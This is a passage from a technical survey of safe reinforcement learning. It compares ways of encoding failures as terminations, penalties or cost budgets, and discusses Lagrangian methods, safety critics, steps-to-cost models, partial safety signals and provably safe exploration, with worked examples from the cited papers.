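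Another complication is that some popular algorithms reward the agent for keeping its choices random, with a weight called the temperature. If a safe action is worth 10 more than an unsafe one, the best policy picks the unsafe action about 0.005% of the time at temperature 1, but 12% of the time at temperature 5. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because every action keeps some probability. However, above a finite penalty, which must increase with the temperature, the most likely action is always safe wherever failure is still avoidable. A designer can therefore train with randomness and deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

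### Looking for the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to find the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as possible whatever its task. They consider undiscounted problems in which unsafe states end the episode, and they allow chance. Their proposed reward for an unsafe ending is

$$\bar R=\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

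where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. The diameter $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to end an episode. The controllability $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. (Policies with equal risk have to be left out of this comparison, or $C$ would be zero.)

In the route example without the shortcut, $D$ is 20 and $C$ is 1. With $R_{\max}$ set to 0, its starting value in their algorithm, $\bar R$ is −20, exactly the −1 for the step into the hazard plus the penalty of 19. With the shortcut, two of the routes differ by only 0.1 in their chance of ending safely, so $C$ falls to 0.1 and $\bar R$ becomes −200, while the true boundary is −101. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their value as exact, but here it is about twice as large as necessary. Their formula does show why the shortcut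 is harder to rule out than the adjacent hazard.

An agent usually cannot calculate $D$ or $C$, since it doesn't know how the environment works. The practical algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as a penalty, which replaces the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. The penalty tends to grow as accidents lower the agent's estimates. In a gridworld with lava, the agent learned a larger penalty when its moves were more likely to go wrong.

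In a Safety Gym task modified so that touching a hazard ended the episode, an agent trained with the algorithm failed much less often than agents trained with constrained policy optimization or a Lagrangian method, even though those methods had a cost budget of zero. It also earned less reward. In the original task, which the theory doesn't cover, a robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The learned penalty still reduced violations there, but the agent struggled to earn reward. The algorithm also still needs a safety signal, because the program has to detect an unsafe state before it can replace the reward.

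### What a cost budget permits

A cost signal leaves the reward unchanged and lets the episode continue, so the designer can limit violations without deciding how much reward to subtract for each one. A Lagrangian method effectively searches for that amount during training.

A positive cost budget permits some violations. With a limit of 25 per episode, a Safety Gym robot can spend 25 steps of every episode inside hazards, or average 25 by spending 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the others. If driving through hazards is faster, an optimal agent has an incentive to use its whole budget. A budget makes more sense for wear on a motor or total exposure to radiation, where the amount matters and a little is tolerable, than for collisions with people.

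With a cost signal, the episode continues after a violation, so the agent can learn how long it stays in danger, which actions lead out, and what lies beyond the unsafe region. The agent in the costly rectangle needs this information to reach its goal. The designer can also distinguish brief violations from long ones. For example, one robot might enter a hazard for a single step in 10% of its episodes, while another gets stuck there for 500 steps in 10% of its episodes. If the first violation ended the episode, both would have a failure rate of 10%. With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, their average costs per episode are 0.1 and 50.

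The difference remains when termination is gradual. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that, like the one for the four-legged robot, reduces current and future reward after a violation. In effect, the method constrains the probability of surviving without a termination, while a budget limits the average total cost. The paper proves that the survival probability can stay the same while the average total cost grows without limit, even in a problem with two states and two actions. The two agree only when the total cost follows a particular exponential distribution across episodes.

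They tested this on Safety-Gymnasium. The match was closest for the simulated ant and half-cheetah. In a task where a car presses buttons, the method with a fixed setting either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. In another, where a robot drives to a goal, neither of their algorithms met the limit after a million steps, though one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 against a limit of 25. They suggest using budgets for quantities an agent can use up, such as fuel, and survival for limits whose violation means something has gone wrong, such as excessive torque in a walking robot.

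A budget for each episode requires more information than an average across episodes. The agent needs to know how much of its budget remains, because it should behave differently after using 24 of its 25 units than after using none. Sun and colleagues tried adding the remaining budget and time to the state in a car navigation task. Ending the episode at the first cost led to less cost and more reward, which suggests that a formulation closer in theory to the designer's wishes can still be harder to learn.

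### Confusing failures, successes and time limits

Errors in the termination flag can undo any of these choices. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

$$y=r+\gamma\,(1-z)\,V(s').$$

The flag $z$ is 1 if the episode has terminated, which removes future rewards from the estimate, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that walking forever is worth 100. If the program marks a time limit as a termination, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, even though the robot was still walking well. With a reward of −1 per step, the same mistake makes reaching the time limit seem better than continuing.

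Pardo and colleagues show the effect in a gridworld with two goals, one more rewarding than the other. An agent that treated time limits as terminations failed to learn the best long-run policy of always going for the more rewarding goal. They corrected this by keeping the future value $V(s')$ in the target when time ran out. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction on simulated walking tasks, particularly for the ant and half-cheetah, which often reach the time limit. It also notes that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented.

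The opposite mistake, marking a fall as a time limit, is more dangerous because the target then includes the estimated value of a robot lying on the floor. The episode ends there, so the agent never collects data from that position to correct the estimate. If the network assigns a fallen robot about the same value as a standing one, falling will not appear to reduce future reward.

A termination signal that excludes time limits still doesn't distinguish success from failure. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025) uses episode length to estimate how unsafe the starting state is. If the limit is $H$ steps and the episode lasts $L$, the state receives a weight of $(H-L)/H$, with a small minimum. With a limit of 500, a robot that falls into lava after 50 steps gives its starting state a weight of 0.9. If reaching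 the goal also ends the episode, a robot that gets there in 50 steps gives its starting state the same weight. A robot that stands still until the time limit gives its starting state the minimum weight, which rates it as safest.

Mehra and colleagues use these weights to choose where the agent should practise, which made learning considerably faster in their maze. At worst, the agent would waste some practice on easy states near the goal. But using the same weights as safety labels would mark those states as dangerous.

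Even a correctly recorded time limit doesn't show that the last state was safe. A robot may already be toppling when the recording stops at step 1,000. A termination can also mark the wrong state as unsafe, for instance when an observer adds up hidden costs and stops the episode once the total is too high. Success, failure and timeout are therefore worth recording separately, along with the reason for each failure, even if the learning algorithm uses only one flag.

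### Which encoding suits which situation

Designers can combine these encodings. A crash can end the episode, incur a penalty and add 1 to a cost that the designer uses for monitoring.

| Situation | Suitable encoding | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The failure physically ends the run, as when a drone crashes | Termination with a penalty | The penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains by stopping early |
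| No failure is acceptable and a reliably safe route exists | A penalty, with or without termination | It also rules out shortcuts with a small chance of failure |
| Failure becomes inevitable long before it happens | A penalty at the earliest detectable point of no return | The discount factor doesn't make the penalty negligible |
| Every route carries some risk | A cost with a budget | The budget is a failure rate the designer would accept in use |
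| The total amount of exposure or wear matters | A cost at every step | An average limit doesn't hide a few very bad episodes |
| The agent has to cross a costly area to finish its task | A cost with a positive budget | The episode continues after the first violation |
| Many graded limits apply and an untrained agent breaks them constantly | Termination of reward with a probability that grows with the violation | Rewards are non-negative, and the remaining small violations are acceptable |
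| The agent reaches its goal | Termination marked as success | Nothing later treats this ending as a failure |
| Time runs out on a task that would otherwise continue | Truncation, with no penalty or cost | The value estimate still includes future reward |

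## What training does with the signal, and what it does without one

Algorithms commonly turn the signal into changes in behaviour by adjusting a penalty on cost, estimating the risk of each action, or estimating how far each state is from danger. All three methods end up treating an unsafe state that produces no signal as safe.

### Adjusting the penalty

In a Lagrangian method, the penalty is the multiplier $\lambda$, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violation. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm averages their total cost, $\hat J_C$, and updates the price:

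$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+K(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

Suppose the step size $K$ is 0.01 and the cost limit $d$ is 25. If episodes cost 75 on average, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5. If the average then drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1.

This update sets the size of the penalty but doesn't determine which actions to avoid. For that, the algorithm also needs a prediction of the cost that follows each action. In the version that *SGPC* (2026) describes, the policy minimises

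$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q_r(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\,Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted future reward and cost. If one action promises 3 more units of reward than another but 2 more units of cost, the policy prefers it until $\lambda$ passes 1.5.

The multiplier $\lambda$ reacts late because it accumulates past violations. It is at its peak when the cost has come back down to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost lower. The agent becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost climbs past the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings or a slow recovery from overshooting in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They reduced the swings by adding two terms to $\lambda$, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds when the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general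 controller and reports less oscillation.

The cost predictions can also be too low, even when the signal is perfect. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two predictions will be 8 three times out of four, so an algorithm that always picks it will predict a cost of 9 on average. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared predictions with the average cost over 1,000 real episodes. Constrained policy optimization and the method of Stooke and colleagues consistently underestimated the cost during training, which made some risky states look safe.

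### Estimating the risk of an action

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability that an action will lead to a violation. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the equation

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An unsafe state has a value of 1. Any other state takes its value from the states that follow, reduced by the discount factor $\gamma$.

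Repeated updates carry a label back to earlier, unrecoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma) gives the example of a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. Suppose the collision is five steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Only the collision produces a signal, but the updates give the state one step before it a value of 0.9, the state two steps before it 0.81, and the state five steps before it 0.59. The designer doesn't need to work out the car's braking distance for these states to receive their values.

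Discounting weakens a distant label, as it does a delayed penalty: at $\gamma=0.9$, a certain collision 50 steps away has a value of only 0.005. The estimate also depends on what the agent does next. If the car could still stop but the current policy brakes only half the time, the critic gives the state five steps before the collision a value of about 0.3. This value falls as the policy learns to brake, but the car that is going too fast to stop will crash under any policy. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on episodes in which it has already screened the actions, so that early, reckless behaviour doesn't make cautious actions look dangerous.

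Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume only a yes-or-no failure signal, and a failure ends the episode. Their agent draws an action from its policy and checks a critic's estimate of the chance of failure. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The method also uses the critic in a Lagrangian update of the policy.

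Their critic deliberately overestimates risk for actions that the policy favours but the data contains too rarely. For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, minimising their training objective gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{usual target}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the action's share of the recorded data in that state and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the policy now picks an action 60% of the time, but only 20% of the recorded actions were of this kind, the critic adds 0.2 to its risk. Once the recorded share also reaches 60%, it adds nothing.

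Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots that drove through mazes, pushed blocks or walked. In the mazes, a robot loses health on every step inside a trap and fails only when its health runs out, so the critic has to propagate the failure label back to the step when the robot entered the trap. The method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. When the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero, the robots still failed quite often early in training, while the critic was inaccurate.

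### Estimating the distance to danger

Strong safety signals can make an agent too cautious to learn its task. Mani and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences. On Island Navigation, an agent that drowned a few times early on gave low values to every cell, even those far from water. It then stopped exploring, so it never collected the data that would have corrected these values. When the researchers gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, it assigned low values only to risky cells and learned to reach the goal.

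The same problem appeared in the task where a robot hand turns a pen. With a lower limit on drops, a hand trained by constrained policy optimization dropped the pen less often but also learned less. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand stopped moving. The main experiments on this task therefore used a limit of 0.1. Resetting the agent's network to erase its early experience is a known remedy for primacy bias, but on the island it caused many more failures with little improvement in performance.

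Since a real agent doesn't usually know its distance from danger, Mani and colleagues train a network, called the steps-to-cost model, to estimate it. At the end of each episode, they label every state with $\delta$, the number of actions the agent took to get from that state to the first unsafe one. If a robot enters water on its sixth move, the label is 6 for its starting cell, 5 for the next and 1 for the cell beside the water. If the episode contains no unsafe state, every state gets the label $H_s$, a fixed safety horizon, which means the state is treated as safe for the whole range the model covers.

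For each state, the model outputs a probability $S_t(s)$ for every possible label $t$ from 1 to $H_s$. Training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{H_s}\mathbb{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log S_t(s),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the label that the state received. If a cell has appeared in ten episodes, with the label 2 in three of them and $H_s$ in the other seven, the best prediction is 30% for 2 and 70% for $H_s$. The policy then receives this whole distribution as part of its observation. The model doesn't block any action, so the policy has to learn what to do with the information.

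Mani and colleagues added the model to existing algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. Besides the pen task, AdroitHandPen, they used SafeMetaDrive, in which a car drives through simulated traffic and each collision has a cost, and the goal and button tasks from Safety Gym. These are the results for constrained policy optimization (CPO):

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with the steps-to-cost model |
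|---|---|---|
| Pen: reward | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% ± 10 | 47% ± 34 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| Goal: reward | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| Goal: cost per 100 training steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Buttons: reward | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| Buttons: cost per 100 training steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |

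With the model, the hand dropped the pen 28% less often and earned 73% more reward. For three other algorithms, the model reduced drops by about 20% to 31%. In the Safety Gym tasks, the improvement was mostly in reward. The cost limit was 10 per episode, or 1 per 100 steps if episodes last 1,000 steps, so CPO with the model was still about 50% over the limit. The driving results varied a lot between seeds, though the average success rate was much higher with the model.

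The benefit seems to come from retaining information from a wide range of experience. When Mani and colleagues replaced the model's output with a single estimate of the current policy's chance of failure, CPO didn't improve, which they attribute to its cost critic already containing this information. A distribution of distances helped somewhat when learned only from the current policy, and helped most when also learned from recent past policies. A model trained on the button task and then frozen also sped up learning on the goal task, although a model trained from scratch on the goal task led to better final performance.

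The long one-way track is a problem for this model because of the safety horizon, $H_s$. Mani and colleagues set it to 80 steps in Safety Gym and 40 elsewhere, so the start of a longer track looks safe, though they consider such cases atypical of most robots. The states before a light bump also get the same labels as those before a serious crash.

### Setting the cost to zero

Suppose a patch of floor damages a robot, but the program returns a cost of 0 there and the episode continues. The robot earns more reward by crossing the patch than by going around it.

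If the robot meets no other hazards, the measured cost is zero and the Lagrangian update becomes $\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\lambda_k-Kd)$. With the earlier values of $K=0.01$ and $d=25$, a multiplier of 2 falls to zero in eight updates. If the budget $d$ is zero, the multiplier stays at 2, but the penalty is still zero because the measured cost is zero. In both cases the robot learns to cross the patch, as it would without a constraint. If other parts of the floor do produce costs, $\lambda$ may stay high, and the patch becomes more attractive in comparison.

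For the safety critic, $I(s)$ is 0 on the patch, so the estimated risk there is $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state. Unless a signalled hazard lies further along the route, the only solution is zero. An initial guess of 0.5 shrinks to less than 0.003 after 50 rounds of updates at $\gamma=0.9$. The extra caution that Bharadhwaj and colleagues add delays this by raising the estimate while crossings are rare in the data, but the effect disappears as crossings accumulate. The action filter then lets the robot cross freely. If every other action leads towards a signalled hazard, the filter can steer the robot onto the patch, since crossing has the lowest estimated risk.

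The steps-to-cost model labels the states on the patch $H_s$, the same label it gives to safe ground. Every uneventful crossing adds more of these labels, and training pushes the predicted probability of being safe towards 1. The policy then receives this prediction as an input. An agent without the model would at least have no explicit feature marking the patch as safe.

Some methods avoid labelling states as safe. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, point out that it is hard to judge whether a state and action will never lead to danger. They therefore train a classifier $F$ to tell examples from episodes that ended in an unsafe state apart from examples drawn from all episodes, and calculate the risk as

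$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid s,a)=\frac{F(s,a)}{1-F(s,a)}.$$

This works well for states that sometimes precede a signalled failure. But if no episode that includes crossing the patch has a recorded failure, the ideal classifier gives the crossing $F=0$, and the estimated risk is again zero. Zhang and Guo define any state with a cost of zero as safe, so that estimate is correct under their definition.

Generalisation can help a little. If the patch looks like others that do produce a cost, a neural network may predict danger there before the robot has visited it. Gao and colleagues use a related idea to correct cost predictions that are too low. They store states that incurred a cost and add an artificial cost to states that resemble them. Their method could protect the robot from an unsignalled patch that is similar enough to a signalled one. A standard critic loses this protection as the robot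 crosses the patch, because each crossing adds a training example with a cost of zero.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, also note that a network's output varies continuously, so it can rate unsafe states as safe when they are close to safe ones. They add a cost based on a safety margin. This gives the network more information near known dangers, but the designer has to include the damaging patch in the function that computes the cost.

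A different failure occurs when the overall cost includes the damage but the predictions for individual actions don't. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the learned model predicts a cost of zero for both, the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. The real cost keeps raising the multiplier without limit, but this has no effect because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero. An engineer could notice the growing multiplier and investigate, whereas on the unsignalled patch the multiplier gives no such warning.

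### When only some hazards produce a signal

Most real systems have signals for some dangers and not for others. In that case, adding a constraint can make an agent less safe than it would have been without one. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes:

| Route | Average reward | True chance of an accident | Chance of a recorded accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 10 | 20% | 0% |
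| C | 8 | 0% | 0% |

Without a constraint, the robot takes route A and has an accident in 5% of its episodes. A cost of 1 per recorded accident and a budget of zero rule out route A. Routes B and C both appear to satisfy the constraint, so the robot takes B for its higher reward. Its recorded accident rate falls from 5% to zero, while its true rate rises to 20%.

A Lagrangian method reaches route B by gradually raising the penalty weight $\lambda$. The penalised reward for route A is $12-0.05\lambda$, which drops below the 10 for route B once $\lambda$ passes 40. The robot then switches to B, where the measured cost is zero, so $\lambda$ stops rising and the robot never moves on to C. If accidents on B also produced a cost, the penalised reward for B would be $10-0.2\lambda$, which is lower than the value for A at every $\lambda$. The robot would stay on A until $\lambda$ passed 80 and then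 switch to C.

The other methods make the same mistake. A safety critic with a threshold below 5% rejects route A and accepts both B and C. The steps-to-cost model predicts some danger on A and none on B or C. Neither method gives the robot a reason to give up the 2 extra units of reward on B.

A stricter budget makes the problem worse. With a budget of 2.5%, the best policy under the recorded costs takes A half the time and B half the time:

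| Budget for recorded accidents | Share of episodes on A | Share on B | True accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Partial signals don't always have this effect. If the hidden risk on route B were 2%, the constraint would reduce the true accident rate from 5% to 2%. If B had a reward of 7, the robot would choose C and have no accidents. The constraint does harm when the most rewarding route without a signal is more dangerous than the route the robot gives up. The cost record can't show whether this has happened, because it would contain the same zeros whether the robot moved to B or C.

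## Limiting the number of unsafe visits

Even a perfect safety signal comes only after the agent has entered an unsafe state, as on the two islands that differ in a single cell. The number of unsafe visits can therefore grow with the number of hazards. If 12 cells of a gridworld are pits and the agent can't generalise from one cell to another, it has to fall into all 12 to find them.

Hazards that do damage only some of the time take longer to find. If an action does damage with probability $p$ on each try, the first damage takes $1/p$ tries on average. A loose stair with a 1 in 50 chance of giving way on each trip takes an average of 50 trips to discover, and there is a 36% chance that the first 50 trips will all be safe.

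### What it costs to find every hazard

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calculates the number of unsafe visits for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the hazards. In the simplest case, the agent repeatedly chooses one of $K$ machines and receives a damage signal, which is 1 if the machine did damage and 0 otherwise. Machine $a$ does damage with probability $\mu_a$ and is unsafe if $\mu_a > 0$. The agent picks at random among the remaining machines and discards a machine the first time it does damage, so it never discards a safe one.

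They define exposure as the number of times the agent uses an unsafe machine, whether or not any damage results. Its expected value is at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{1}{\mu_a},$$

however long the agent continues. For example, suppose 3 of 10 machines are unsafe and each does damage 10% of the time. On average, the agent finds all three after about 158 tries. About 30 of those tries are on unsafe machines, and exactly 3 do damage.

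The agent has more accidents if the designer tolerates some damage, because one accident no longer proves that a machine is bad. Castellano and colleagues then use a statistical test, and the agent discards a machine once the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the designer accepts a damage rate of up to 10%, and wants at most a 5% chance of discarding a machine whose rate is 5% or less. The agent will try a machine just over the 10% limit roughly 150 times, and cause damage about 15 times, before discarding it.

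In a Markov decision process, an action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Castellano and colleagues call a state and action unsafe if every policy that continues from there has some chance of damage. The agent stores a number $B(s,a)$ for each pair, initially 0, and after each step updates it using the damage signal $d$ and the next state $s'$:

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

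If there is damage, $\log(1-d)$ is $-\infty$, which rules the action out permanently. Once every action in a state has the value $-\infty$, any action that leads to that state gets the same value when the agent next tries it. The update has no discount factor, so unlike a safety critic's estimate, the warning doesn't weaken with distance from the damage.

The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

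$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur, and $\ell$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its damage. Expected exposure has the same limit, since the agent can't make more unsafe choices than choices. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho=0.1$ and a delay of 5 steps, the limit is over 100,000. Castellano and colleagues concede that the bound is loose, and offer it as proof that the number is finite.

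This result requires finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to try any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot usually can't start its next trial from whichever state the algorithm chooses. The algorithm also keeps trying every action it hasn't ruled out, so it finds hazards that a more cautious agent might never approach.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot moved around a square room with an obstacle in the middle, and each episode ended after 100 steps or when the robot hit something. Two million episodes of mostly random movement produced a map of unsafe actions. An agent that used this map while learning to reach a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs, whereas an ordinary agent succeeded in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes. But this comparison doesn't count the collisions in the two million mapping episodes.

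To learn which states are unsafe without visiting them, an agent needs some information before it starts exploring. If people don't label the states, designers usually provide a baseline policy, a safe region with a measurable margin, or practice in a simulator.

### Starting from a baseline policy

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a baseline policy and its expected cost per episode, $C_b$, which must be strictly below the limit $C$. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the cost of each action.

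The agent follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. Before each later episode, it estimates the transition probabilities and costs from its data and adds a penalty to the estimated cost of every action. The penalty is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as the data accumulate. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose penalised cost is within the limit. To stop the penalties from discouraging all exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

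With high probability, the agent's policy has an expected cost of at most $C$ in every episode, including the first, and the total reward lost while learning grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

The gap between $C_b$ and $C$ is what pays for exploration. In one of their tests, an episode has six steps, each step costs 0 or 1, the limit is 3 and the baseline costs 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure of the baseline's cost but knows nothing about some alternative, which could cost as much as 6. It can safely follow the alternative with probability $q$ as long as

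$$0.6\,(1-q)+6q\le 3,$$

which allows $q$ up to 44%. If the baseline cost 2.7, the agent could try the alternative only 9% of the time. The opening period would also be much longer, because the bound on its length grows with $1/(C-C_b)^2$. Reducing the gap from 2.4 to 0.3 multiplies the bound by 64.

A baseline policy therefore still lets the agent enter unsafe states, including for the first time, at a rate the designer has accepted. If the limit is zero, DOPE can't be used, because costs are never negative and so no baseline can have a cost below the limit.

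Bura and colleagues count a violation only when a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so a policy with three costly steps in every episode of the six-step test would have no violations. Violation counts in different papers can refer to states, episodes or averages, so readers should check which is meant before comparing them.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores without a reward and must later find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. The agent knows the cost function and starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a known amount $\kappa$. It follows the baseline until its model is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is safe with some room to spare. It then considers only policies whose estimated cost plus the possible error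 is within the limit, and picks the one its model is least certain about. With high probability, every exploration policy meets the limit on expected cost.

The title is true of how the number of episodes depends on the size of the problem, but the safety limit can still be expensive. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best known bound without a constraint is $H|S|^2|A|/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. If the constraint applies only during exploration, the bound becomes

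$$\frac{H|S|^2|A|}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that no episode's total exceeds 1. On the island, with a limit of one drowning per hundred episodes, $\Delta$ is at most 0.01, so $1/\Delta^2$ is at least 10,000. This is an upper bound and the true price may be lower, but the bound doesn't show that strict limits come almost free.

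Both results apply mainly to problems small enough to estimate from counts, although Huang and colleagues also treat larger problems whose transitions have a simple hidden structure. Wendl and colleagues extend the approach to continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car. Their agent learns a model of the dynamics and trains in episodes simulated with it. Whenever the fallback rule would hand control to the baseline, the simulated episode ends with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would collect from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline when it can safely collect more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain keeps it exploring.

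They prove that with high probability every episode's expected cost stays within the limit, and that the average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods often explored first and pursued reward afterwards, so they could guarantee a good final policy but not good performance during learning.

But the baseline has to be better than the one DOPE needs. From every state, the baseline's future cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A driving policy that is safe when it begins at the starting line wouldn't qualify if it couldn't handle a skid. The proof also requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change between similar states. It doesn't cover the practical version, which uses neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree.

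Wendl and colleagues tested this version on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, the reward roughly doubled while the average cost stayed within its limit. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator. However, the limit applied to total cost, so some contact with the tyres was still possible. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

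### Expanding a safe region

If even one visit to an unsafe state is unacceptable, limiting the average cost is not enough. The agent has to judge whether a state is safe before entering it, which is possible if it can measure a safety margin and that margin changes gradually from one state to the next.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm called SafeMDP for this case. Its assumptions are similar to those in the earlier Mars rover example: known moves, a safe starting set, noisy measurements of the margin, and a known limit $L$ (the Lipschitz constant) on how much the margin changes per unit of distance. The lowest acceptable margin is $h$.

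The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the margin everywhere with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at unvisited points from measurements at similar ones. The model gives each state a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, and the range between them narrows as measurements accumulate.
2. Certify every state $s$ for which some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies the margin rule, $l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
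3. Keep only the certified states that the agent can reach from the current safe set and from which it can safely return.
4. Find the states in this set where a measurement as high as $u$ would certify somewhere new.
5. Travel to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe route, and take a measurement.
6. Stop when no such state remains, or when their uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance.

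Suppose the lower bound at the agent's position is 0.9, $L$ is 0.2 and $h$ is 0.5. The rule certifies a state at distance $d$ if

$$0.9-0.2\,d\ge 0.5,$$

so it certifies everything up to distance 2. At that distance the margin could be as low as 0.5, so the agent can't extend the region further without a new measurement. If it moves two cells east and finds a lower bound of 0.8 there, the rule certifies another 1.5 units, which adds one more cell. If the lower bound in that cell is 0.65, the next 0.75 units are safe, but the next cell is a whole unit away. The agent stops in that direction, even if the next cell has a margin of 0.55 and is perfectly safe.

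Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that this reasoning can reach, up to the chosen tolerance. The proof also requires a known bound on how complicated the safety function is.

Researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre map of Martian terrain, with a simulated rover that could be damaged by climbing a slope steeper than 30 degrees. They set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe climb. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early on, and one that ignored the slope limit drove into a crater. The theorem's settings were too cautious for practical use, so the researchers chose narrower confidence ranges and used them directly to classify moves, without the margin rule. The successful run is therefore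 evidence for the general approach, but the theorem didn't guarantee its success.

Gaussian processes also become slow as measurements accumulate, since doubling their number makes the standard computation take about eight times as long. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses them in an algorithm that first expands the safe region and then looks for the best policy inside it. The September 2026 algorithm by Murali and colleagues keeps these two phases but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average.

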